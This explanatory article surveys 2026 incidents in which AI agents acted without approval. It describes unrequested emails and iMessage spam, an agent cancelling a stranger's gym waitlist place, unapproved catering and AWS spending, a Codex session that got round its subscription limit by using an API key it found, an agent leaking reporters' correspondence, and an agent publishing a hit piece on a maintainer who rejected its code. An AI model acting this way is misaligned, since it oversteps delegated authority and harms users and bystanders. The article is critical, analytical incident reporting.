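# Everyday harm caused by unsupervised AI agents: unwanted bookings, unexpected bills and exposed personal data

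## What are these incidents, and how does an agent come to act alone?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching a mailbox, filling in a form or paying for a ticket. In 2026 several companies began offering such agents as personal assistants, and some of the agents have done things their users never asked for. In August of that year, for example, an invitation-only assistant called Instinct sent an email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, without checking with her first. The email was innocuous, but Stanton said it broke her trust, and she cut off the assistant's access to her mail, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI failures. Instinct's operator later said it had made changes to prevent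 some actions.

The case is minor, but it meets the three tests that define this class of incident: the agent itself took the consequential action, no person approved it, and it had consequences for a real person or organization.

In many "AI incidents", a person did the damage on a model's advice, or an intruder broke into an AI system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, therefore records separately whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a human acted on the AI's output, or the source only elicited a response from the model. It counts even an automatic fetch of a web resource as agent action if the system made the consequential request with no human choice in between.

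For the second test, approval means approving the particular action at the time. Someone who tells an agent to sell a keyboard has approved the task, but has not yet approved accepting a stranger's offer. Kumar and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade autonomy. They rate a coding agent on the programming platform Replit as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, although all of them fell within a task the user had delegated. A standing permission does not count as approval here, because the user has no chance to check the message or purchase before it goes out. One can object that the user has approved whatever follows from the permission. That objection may matter a good deal in disputes over who should pay, but it is a weak account of how the harm happens.

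The harm must also have actually happened, because a flaw shown in a test is evidence only that harm is possible. In July 2025 the Replit agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues classify the deletion as realized harm. They classify the Copilot leak as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer, even though the paper on the leak has "real-world exploit" in its title.

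*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a similar distinction from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event in which it plausibly could. Its list of harms covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An unexpected bill fits that list fairly easily, but Stanton's email barely does. The paper defines agent incidents more loosely, as events involving agent use that directly or indirectly cause harm, and this definition doesn't specify how small a harm can be.

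### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A program around it, often called the harness, does everything else, and the exchange between the two is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and describes it as the core of every AI agent.

Suppose a user types "find a plumber who can come this week". The harness puts that goal into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action through software, such as a web search. If the model requests a search, the harness runs it, adds the results to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model may then request emails to three local firms. The harness sends them,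 adds the outcome to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model outputs a message without a tool call, such as "I have contacted three plumbers", and control returns to the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point.

The obvious point for a person to intervene is between the model's request and its execution. The harness can add a confirmation step, in which it holds the email, shows it to the user and waits for a click before sending it. This step is more reliable if the harness enforces it, because then it works whatever the model produces. Codex's prompt, for instance, includes text on when to ask the user for permission to run a command, but that instruction works only as long as the model follows it. Protection can also differ between tools within one agent. Codex has a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a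 command can reach, but Bolin says that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails.

Users also choose to let agents act without checking each action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users tended to switch to automatic approval, but they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. This is a reasonable way to supervise software when users can undo its mistakes, but an email to a stranger is harder to undo than an edit to a file.

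The loop can also start without a person, because a timer or an incoming message can trigger it. When it ends, the user sees a closing message, which is itself model output. To check what the agent did, such as which emails it sent and which files it changed, the user has to look elsewhere.

### Delegated authority

An agent can do much harm only if it has delegated authority, meaning the accounts, keys, payment methods and permissions that a user has handed over. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compares this to giving someone "your keys and a to-do list". The article describes a Toronto man whose "always allow" permissions let Meta's assistant Muse give his home address to a buyer, although he had assumed that it would ask him first.

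Users can easily grant an agent more access than they realize, because permissions tend to cover a whole account while an errand needs only part of it. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access, meaning more tools than the task requires, among the conditions that contribute to incidents. In Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, gives the example of an agent that is on a restaurant's reservation page while it also has access to a calendar full of personal information. Each permission is harmless by itself, but the agent can combine them in ways nobody has reviewed.

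Users can only partly withdraw the authority they give an agent. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that an agent with access to a credit card account reads the whole transaction history within seconds, and that a user who later revokes access cannot take back what the agent has already read.

### Tokens, metered billing and the context window

Models process text as tokens, which are roughly word fragments. Companies that host models commonly charge for the tokens in both the harness's prompt and the model's reply. A fee for each use of a model or online service through its programming interface (API) is called an API charge.

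The loop makes these charges grow faster than a newcomer would expect, because every cycle sends the earlier record again. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each cycle adds *d* more, then *n* cycles send a total of

*nP* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. Take a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per cycle, figures chosen only for illustration. After 100 cycles the latest prompt is 104,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 5.45 million in all. After 200 cycles the total is 20.9 million, nearly four times as much for twice the steps. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends. Caching softens it: the host reuses its earlier computation on the unchanged start of the prompt, and the model's work then grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. The saving fails when something near the start changes, such as the set of tools.

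The loop that Bolin describes stops when the model requests no more tool calls, regardless of cost. A spending limit has to come from somewhere else, such as the harness, the model host or the payment card. To help a user who is asleep, it has to be a hard cap that halts the work, because an alert only reports the spending. Tool calls can also run up charges of their own. For example, a rented server that an agent starts keeps costing money after the loop has ended.

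The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call (input and output together), also limits how long the record can grow. When a conversation in Codex passes a set threshold, the harness replaces the record with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Users of an early version had to trigger compaction by hand, but Codex now does it automatically.

Compaction can weaken supervision because the record it shortens includes the user's instructions. "Ask me before you send anything", typed into the chat on Monday, is one line among thousands by Wednesday, and the agent will keep following it only if the shortened record preserves it. Bolin describes a compacted record that includes an encrypted item meant to keep the model's understanding of the conversation, so compaction could lose any given line but won't necessarily do so. Rules in Codex's separate instructions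 field are safer, since compaction replaces only the conversation. Few people who type a rule into a chat window will know about this difference.

### OpenClaw and the hosted assistants

Many of the documented cases involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Some reports still use its earlier names, which include Clawdbot and Moltbot. It drew little attention until late January 2026, when a post on a technology forum quickly led to millions of installations, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed*.

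OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, and the user talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or a similar service. It can read and write files, use email and calendars, browse websites and spend money. The software is free, but the user chooses a model to connect it to, and the model's host may charge by the token. OpenClaw keeps its memory between sessions in plain text files. One of these, HEARTBEAT.md, sets when and how the agent connects to different applications, so it can start work without a message from anyone. Another, SOUL.md, contains the rules for the agent's behaviour, which both the user and the agent can edit.

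OpenClaw's abilities are small add-on programs called "skills". Goldman points out that the agent selects and chains these without the user opening each one, as they would an ordinary app, so a small mistake in the permissions can spread. *Agents Unleashed* reports that users ran into cost overruns and exposed credentials in the first weeks. One man said that his agent had registered a phone number by itself, waited until morning and called him, though his account is the only evidence for this.

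The assistants that followed require much less of the user, because a company runs the agent on its own cloud computers. Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026. It can browse, fill in forms, make purchases and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. Meta has said that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, but has also warned that it may "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Downloads don't measure active users, but the figure gives an idea of how quickly agents spread beyond hobbyists.

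OpenAI announced its own line of agents, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees, which guards against leaked passwords but not against mistaken purchases from those accounts. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background. OpenAI says that in this mode it can only read, not send messages or change anything in an app. If the restriction holds, a dot that starts work unprompted cannot cause an incident like Stanton's.

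Instinct comes from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco start-up. Users reach it by text message or phone call, and it uses websites much as a person would, so it can work with services that have no interface for software. OKDiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp* reports that it was still an invitation-only test version that autumn. Its founder, Noah Shinn, has claimed transactions worth close to a billion dollars a year. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* notes that the company has not explained how it reached that figure or said how many users it has.

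### Attacks, stolen keys and wrong answers

Several other problems look similar to the victim. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent carries them out. The Copilot demonstration worked this way. The agent still acts without approval, but an attacker caused the action, and the remedies come largely from computer security.

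This category also excludes charges made with stolen API keys, because a person spent the money. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to a service, and a thief who copies one can run up a bill as large as any that a runaway agent produces. If an agent published the key, publishing it counts as the agent's act, but the theft is still the thief's act. A chatbot's wrong answer differs from an agent's action because a person takes the last step, after reading the answer and having the chance to check it.

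Incidents are harder to sort this way when an outsider contributes to them. In the Muse case, an honest buyer asked where to collect a keyboard. Without his question, the agent would have had no reason to send the address. Kumar and colleagues count an event as a safety failure only if no adversary supplied the trigger, so this case still qualifies. Their registry also includes the Remoteli bot, which selected text from the input it monitored and published it with no person in between, so whoever wrote that input influenced the bot's output.

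Attacks are hard to separate from ordinary dealings because a buyer's message and an attacker's message both arrive as text that the harness adds to the prompt. Developers try to train models to give more weight to the operator's instructions than to text from tools, which Ezell and colleagues describe as an instruction hierarchy, but this helps little with a polite question that contains no instruction. A workable dividing line is whether the outsider tried to redirect the agent or dealt with it as they would with its owner. Even so, someone who means harm could ask for the address in the same words as the honest buyer, and the agent's logs of the two conversations would be identical.

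## What happened when agents contacted people or made bookings without approval?

In most of the documented cases, a user gave an agent access to an account for a limited task, and the agent used it to send a message or make a booking that affected someone who had never used the agent. The cases vary considerably in how much the user had asked for and in whether anyone could fix the problem afterwards.

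### Messages from a user's own account

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, began trying out OpenClaw in late January 2026. He had the agent compile a news digest and email it to him at 5:30 every morning, then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. By his account in Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and spammed other contacts too.

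An agent only needs to write to its user to deliver a news digest. While Boyd's agent could only send him email, a fault would just have cluttered his inbox. Once it had one more permission, the same fault also affected his phone contacts. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's article, doesn't give the cause of the messages, their contents or the number of other people who received them. The agent was collecting news, so it may have read a web page with planted instructions, but nobody has reported finding any, and a malfunction seems more likely.

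Boyd, who reported the episode himself, added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code after the messages had gone out. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," he told Bloomberg. Steinberger, OpenClaw's developer, said that the tool was unfinished, that the main security breaches come from users who haven't read its guidelines, and that the project is for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks. This defence is weak in Boyd's case, because an engineer who can patch the code is close to the user Steinberger had in mind, and Boyd's contacts had no reason to read any guidelines.

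The email Instinct sent from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account was a much smaller incident than Boyd's, although Instinct can have far more access than Boyd gave OpenClaw. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* lists email, messages, calendars, audio, location and screen data as information it can access. Stanton reported the email herself, and disconnecting her account couldn't unsend it.

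Some summaries overstate the Instinct case. *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an entry labelled "AI generated" in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, says that the assistant sent emails without consent and kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access. Stanton's own report concerns only one email. The second claim seems to come from Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, who found that Instinct could still summarise her emails three hours after she had disconnected her Google account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* explains that Instinct had kept copies of her emails, the latest of which dated from before the disconnection. Keeping those copies is a privacy problem, but it doesn't show that the assistant was still reading her inbox.

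The OECD monitor classes the Instinct case as a hazard because nobody has documented actual harm. That is defensible for an innocuous email, but it would look odd if the assistant had sent something embarrassing the same way. Other products now let users give an assistant the same freedom. In August 2026, Anthropic's assistant Claude became able to send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without confirmation if the user turns this on, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026). The monitor recorded no incidents from that feature at the time.

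### The Manchester meetup

In Manchester, Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, ran a project in which agents organised a technology networking event, a task that involved contacting strangers from the start. One of the agents, Gaskell, ran on OpenClaw with a model from Anthropic and emailed reporters to publicise the event. A Semafor journalist who received one of these emails wrote that seven agents were organising the event and three people were overseeing them. The event's page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), describes the meetup as organised and coordinated "entirely by Gaskell". It lists a free evening at a city-centre hotel on 1 April, with a keynote on AI for estate agents.

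The journalist replied to Gaskell with some tests, and Gaskell correctly produced the first 100 digits of pi. It also disclosed that it had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters. When the journalist asked which ones, Gaskell refused to answer, saying that media lists were confidential. But when the journalist then asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell handed over the reporters' names and some of their email exchanges.

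Gaskell treated the names as confidential when the journalist asked for a list, but released them as part of a log. Nazir attributed this to the agents not knowing the difference between a public and a private conversation. He also complained that the context window was too small, which may explain other lapses but doesn't obviously explain this one, because the refusal and the disclosure came in the same correspondence. The journalist was probing for weaknesses, so this is not a clean example of a failure without an adversary, although a second question was enough to get the names.

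According to the logs, another agent on the team had also placed a catering order for £1,426 (about $1,900) without approval, and had lost its email access as a result. Revoking access limits what the agent can do next, but does nothing about the order. Semafor doesn't report whether the food was delivered, or whether anyone cancelled the order or paid for it. The journalist's account of the order also came through Gaskell, whose replies are model output. The order probably happened, since the figure is specific and Nazir spoke to the journalist, but a caterer's invoice would be better evidence.

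It is also unclear how many of Gaskell's emails were unapproved. Publicity was part of the project, and someone may have approved the plan to contact reporters. It seems much less likely that anyone approved sending one reporter's correspondence to another.

### The gym waiting list

In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne and runs an AI company that produces documents, used the AI agent OpenClaw to book a pilates class that was often full. The incident became known in August, when ABC News in Australia reported it. Bird gave the agent instructions through WhatsApp, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He had previously used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report.

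The agent first found a flaw in the gym's booking software that made it possible to book classes further ahead than the rules permitted. Accounts differ on whether this meant weeks or months. The BBC reports that the agent made such bookings, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it only offered to.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed the person in first place while testing what the software would allow. The software did not check whether users were entitled to cancel a place. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message from the ABC report: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

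Bird asked the agent to undo the change. It apologised and replied that it could not restore the person, who would have to rejoin the list. Someone who had been next in line would presumably have gone to the back. The gym's staff might have been able to repair the list by hand if they had heard in time. Bird had the agent write an email to warn the software provider about the flaw, but The Indian Express reported that the agent sent the draft back to him on WhatsApp, so it is unclear when the provider received it. The provider declined to discuss specific security matters and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*.

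Bird's question about the waiting list matters, but retellings tend to leave it out. Entrepreneur describes the agent's second step as "completely unprompted", even though its next sentence mentions that Bird had asked to move up. The summary in the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* omits the question, and the title makes it sound as if the agent had cancelled its own user's place.

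A reader who commented on Schneier's post asked why Bird was alarmed, given that he had asked the agent to move him up. The question has some merit, because the agent could only have moved Bird to the top of the waiting list by moving three other people down. Bird also made the request after the agent had told him it could get round one of the gym's rules, so he had some warning of how it might act.

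Even so, Bird asked whether something was possible, and the agent could have answered without cancelling anyone's place. It found out whether the software would allow a cancellation by cancelling a real person's place. Moving ahead of someone in a queue is also different from removing them from it, and Bird said he had never intended to cancel anyone's spot. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency that covers cyber security, said the agent did what the user requested in an unintended way that he "didn't explicitly approve". The ASD treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. Schneier, a security writer, had been using this sort of story as a hypothetical in his talks about "AI genies", which grant a wish in a way the person didn't want.

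The shortcut only moved Bird up one place, leaving two people ahead of him. Getting him to the top the same way would have meant removing both of them too.

All of this depends on Bird's account and the messages he says he received. He has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to be interviewed by the BBC. The ASD's notice relies on the ABC report, so it isn't independent confirmation. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April and lists the removed gym member, unnamed, as an affected party. The OECD monitor classes it as an incident rather than a hazard because the agent's action denied another person fair access. Losing a place on a waiting list is a small harm, but no one has shown that Instinct's email did even that much harm to its recipient.

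### Profiles and posts that nobody asked for

Agents have also presented people to the public in ways they didn't choose. Jack Luo set up an OpenClaw agent because he "wanted to explore its capabilities", and told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. He then discovered that it was screening potential dates for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their owners. The news agency AFP reported his story in February 2026, and The Star carried it as *Hot bots* (2026).

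Programmers built the first site with that name as an experiment, and a company called Nectar AI then created its own version, according to the AFP article as published in the Taipei Times (2026). Luo's case is a weaker example than Boyd's of an agent going beyond its task, because Luo's instruction was very broad and a dating site is arguably one of the "other platforms" he mentioned. His agent hadn't found him a match by the time of the report, so the consequences for other people were probably slight. An owner can also usually close a profile that he knows about.

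AFP found that "June Wu", the third "most wanted" profile on Nectar AI's site, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong told AFP that she had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She wanted the profile taken down and said she felt "very vulnerable" because she had not consented.

Chong was clearly harmed, but it isn't clear that an agent was responsible. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. However, according to The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans*, Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's pictures. If he is right, a person chose the photographs, and the case is closer to ordinary impersonation. Chun's explanation is more plausible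 because the fake account would already have supplied a face and a name, which the agent only had to copy to the dating site. It also fits 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, which found that much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook clearly came from people.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, which he rejected. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post claimed that he had closed the request because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame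 him into accepting the code.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to The Decoder, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. He also said he had not asked for the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh. If that's true, this is one of the clearest cases of an unapproved action, since the operator had set a programming task and the agent published an attack on a reviewer. But the claim comes from an anonymous person with an obvious interest in making it, and 404 Media was still writing of an "alleged" agent.

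### Calendar invitations

None of the cases above involves an agent sending calendar invitations to strangers, and there is no well-documented first-hand account of this. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because OpenClaw and Instinct can both connect to calendars, and an invitation is such a minor nuisance that most recipients would delete it without writing about it.

The nearest documented case is a 2025 experiment in which four agents chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people. They spent weeks emailing venues and made the RSVP form. On 18 June, 23 people gathered in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. The public project was meant to show what agents would do, so the emails hardly departed from the plan. But the experiment shows that agents could already handle invitations to a real event several months before the cases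 above.

### The cost to people who never chose an agent

Users can at least protect themselves. Boyd patched his software, Stanton disconnected her email, and when an OpenClaw agent began deleting Summer Yue's emails, she could run to the computer that hosted it, as she wrote in a post that Willison quoted. Other people affected by an agent don't have these options. The gym member could not revoke the agent's access or read its logs, and may never have learned why they disappeared from the list.

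Recipients often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. Gaskell identified itself as one, so the Semafor journalist knew to test it. But an iMessage from Boyd's account or an email from Stanton's would ordinarily look as if the account's owner had written it. If the message is strange or offensive, it harms the owner's relationship with the recipient before the owner can explain that software sent it.

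People can also be harmed when they reply to an agent. The other reporters whom Gaskell had contacted only answered a publicity email, and some of their messages reached a journalist at another outlet. They couldn't have prevented this by being careful with their own settings. Similarly, the caterer in Manchester received what would have looked like a normal order.

For volunteers, the main harm is lost time, because an agent can produce contributions much faster than a person can review them. Shambaugh rejected the agent's code under a matplotlib rule requiring a human contributor, according to Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*. He then had to answer a public attack and deal with press coverage that included quotations an AI system had invented and attributed to him, which was far more work than the small code change would have been. The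 article says he came forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy".

Wikipedia's volunteer editors had a similar experience with an agent called Tom, which wrote and submitted articles. After they banned it, it published several blog posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. In one post, it objected that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its topics. The editors had spent effort questioning a program as they would normally question the author of a doubtful article.

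Even finding someone to complain to can be difficult. Stanton at least knew which company ran Instinct, but Shambaugh initially had only the name of a GitHub account. Nobody knew who owned the agent, and its operator later apologised without giving his name.

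## How do agents run up bills that nobody approved?

An agent's unwanted messages often affect someone else, but the bill for its spending usually goes to the person who gave it a card or an access key. That bill can grow for hours or days before the person checks the account.

Ordinary agent work is cheap. *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap* (Dolezal, 2026) estimates that the same 49 programming tasks cost $44.00 with Claude Code and $27.29 with Codex, or about 90 and 56 cents a task. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are estimates from session logs and were published by a company that sells software for coding agents. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*.

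Some very large bills are intentional. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, who now works for OpenAI, posted a dashboard showing $1,305,088.81 of API charges in 30 days. The charges came from about 100 Codex instances that a team of three ran on the OpenClaw project. OpenAI pays for this, and Steinberger describes the spending as research. The bills in the cases below are much smaller, but nobody had approved them.

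### Oversized infrastructure

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 introduced itself on the network's code-hosting site as "a friendly AI agent". It said its user wanted it to join DN42 and build an index of the network, and it asked an administrator to handle the registration. The user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, would expire. Members told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission, according to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) by Lan Tian, a network engineer who takes part in DN42.

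Building an index would involve port scanning, or sending requests to many addresses to see which services answer. Many members don't mind this. Lan Tian says people who scan DN42 usually announce it on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

The agent rented five AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection. It also added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, and small programs that AWS runs on demand. It planned to scan DN42 "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity", according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers, and members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the whole job.

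Extra bandwidth wouldn't have made a complete scan possible. Lan Tian's post discusses how long it would take to scan the address range fd00::/8, which contains 2^120 addresses. A 20 Gbps link can carry roughly 30 million of the smallest packets a second, so trying every address would take about 10^21 years. Any practical scan has to start from addresses that are probably in use, which is presumably why members thought a small server would be enough.

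The agent had described its servers in a template, which AWS can use to build the whole set automatically. It then made the mistake more expensive by applying the template repeatedly, adding another copy of the set each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, or roughly $270 an hour. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Nobody has shown that the operator went bankrupt, so the title of Lan Tian's post is probably an exaggeration.

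The operator had approved the scan and given the agent full access to AWS, but there is no sign that they approved these servers. According to the blog Tutorial of Life (2026), the operator stopped the agent, then wrote that there were "much charges on card" and that they would start a smaller agent with a restricted key. InfoQ quotes a different lesson from the operator, that "next time a better agent is needed". The restricted key seems more useful, because a more capable agent with full access could still rent the wrong servers.

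DN42's members also contributed to the waste. Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Egress is outgoing data, which AWS charges for. Someone also sent the agent to a tarpit, a website that produces endless nonsense to use up a crawler's resources. This seems to have failed, because the agent replied that the page contained only random words.

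This makes DN42 a less clear example of a failure without an adversary than people usually assume. Lan Tian's post describes the servers before the pranks, so the oversized design was probably the agent's own. But no published breakdown of the bill separates the cost of the servers from the cost of the traffic, and the pranks could have added anything from a few dollars to a large share. The post is also a bystander's account, and the amount of the bill presumably came from the operator. One member suspected a scam at the outset because the first message didn't sound much like an agent and mentioned a deadline. Members later banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part.

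### Repetition

An agent can also run up a bill on the right equipment by repeating the same work. In July 2026, after two weeks in Europe, Semafor's technology editor Reed Albergotti found that OpenAI was repeatedly charging him $5, sometimes more than 20 times a day. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) traces the charges to a software glitch about a month earlier that had erased all his Codex chats. He reinstalled the app and asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, but the agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data.

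Albergotti was abroad, and his connection was too poor to check on the agent, which was running on a computer he accessed remotely. He had also never limited the automatic top-ups, so his account bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran out. The total came to just under $500, or nearly 100 top-ups, and he got no refund.

There is little reason to doubt the amount, because Albergotti is reporting charges to his own account and blames himself for most of what happened. The cause is less certain. The explanation he got from Codex was that the agent had taken the project's prompt, which Codex had written, "too literally". Models can produce a plausible explanation for almost any failure, and Albergotti doesn't mention any logs that would confirm this one.

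An agent can run up costs even while it waits. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines "goal mode", in which Codex keeps working until it reaches a goal set by the user. The software restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and makes it check again to prove that it is still waiting. With every check, the model rereads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Out of 3,808 sessions in the company's archive, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. Some of that was useful work, since people presumably choose goal mode for long jobs that use more tokens anyway, but rereading the whole context during a wait was not.

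In the largest reported loss from repetition, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 "high-cost" API calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes the incident in its summary of *AI Risk and Resilience*, a report by Google's security business, Mandiant.

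*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a global financial-services company had deployed the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, meaning a faulty entry in a field that was supposed to be empty, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more paid calls with each attempt. The agent could read and write to the company's billing databases, which may be how one faulty record came to disrupt live transactions.

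The figures work out at about $3.33 a call and four calls a second, which is hard to reconcile with a single agent stuck in a loop. By comparison, the 7.6 million requests on Steinberger's dashboard cost an average of 17 cents each. *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, $3.33 buys about 670,000 input tokens or 110,000 output tokens, and no model can process that much in a quarter of a second. If the figures are right, either many calls ran at the same time or the charges were for something other than a language model, such as expensive database queries. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill addresses this.

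The general pattern is believable. According to Vaughan (2026), a catalogue of 63 budget overruns between 2023 and 2026 lists "retry amplification" as one of eight common failures. Vaughan's example is an agent that retries a failed tool call indefinitely. But the company in the accounting case is unnamed and nobody has published an invoice, so the $50,000 figure rests on Mandiant's account alone. Mandiant investigates such incidents professionally, which is a reason to take its account seriously, but it also sells protection against them.

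### Switching to a paid route

Users can pay for Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, which has usage limits, or with an API key, which charges only for the tokens Codex uses, according to OpenAI's *codex manual*. A subscriber might reasonably expect the limit to cap their spending, since Codex stops when the allowance runs out unless they buy more credits. But the limit only caps spending if the agent can't reach another way to pay.

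In July 2026 a developer split a large image and video analysis job between ten Codex sessions on a subscription, and told each one to keep working until its batch was complete. The developer, who uses the name dev112 on OpenAI's forum, describes in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) how one session wrote Python scripts that sent the work directly to OpenAI's metered API. The scripts took the API key from .env, the settings file for the developer's own application. The file was in the agent's working folder, so the agent didn't have to break into anything. The scripts also used a key for Google's Gemini models from the same file.

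The billing export shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, all through one OpenAI key. OpenAI's dashboard showed a cost of about $453. The account recharged automatically from the developer's card three times, for a total of $329.25, and the July bill reached $812.47 although the developer had set a monthly limit of $600. Gemini usage was also charged, but dev112 couldn't say how much of it came from the agent, because the application used the same key.

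This is the best documented of the cases here, and its numbers are consistent. The export lists 56.3 million input tokens and 5.9 million output tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list price, those tokens would cost $458.50, within about 1% of the amount on the dashboard. Such a close match would be unlikely if the figures were wrong, but it doesn't prove them, because the dashboard lists the calls under an earlier model, GPT-5.5.

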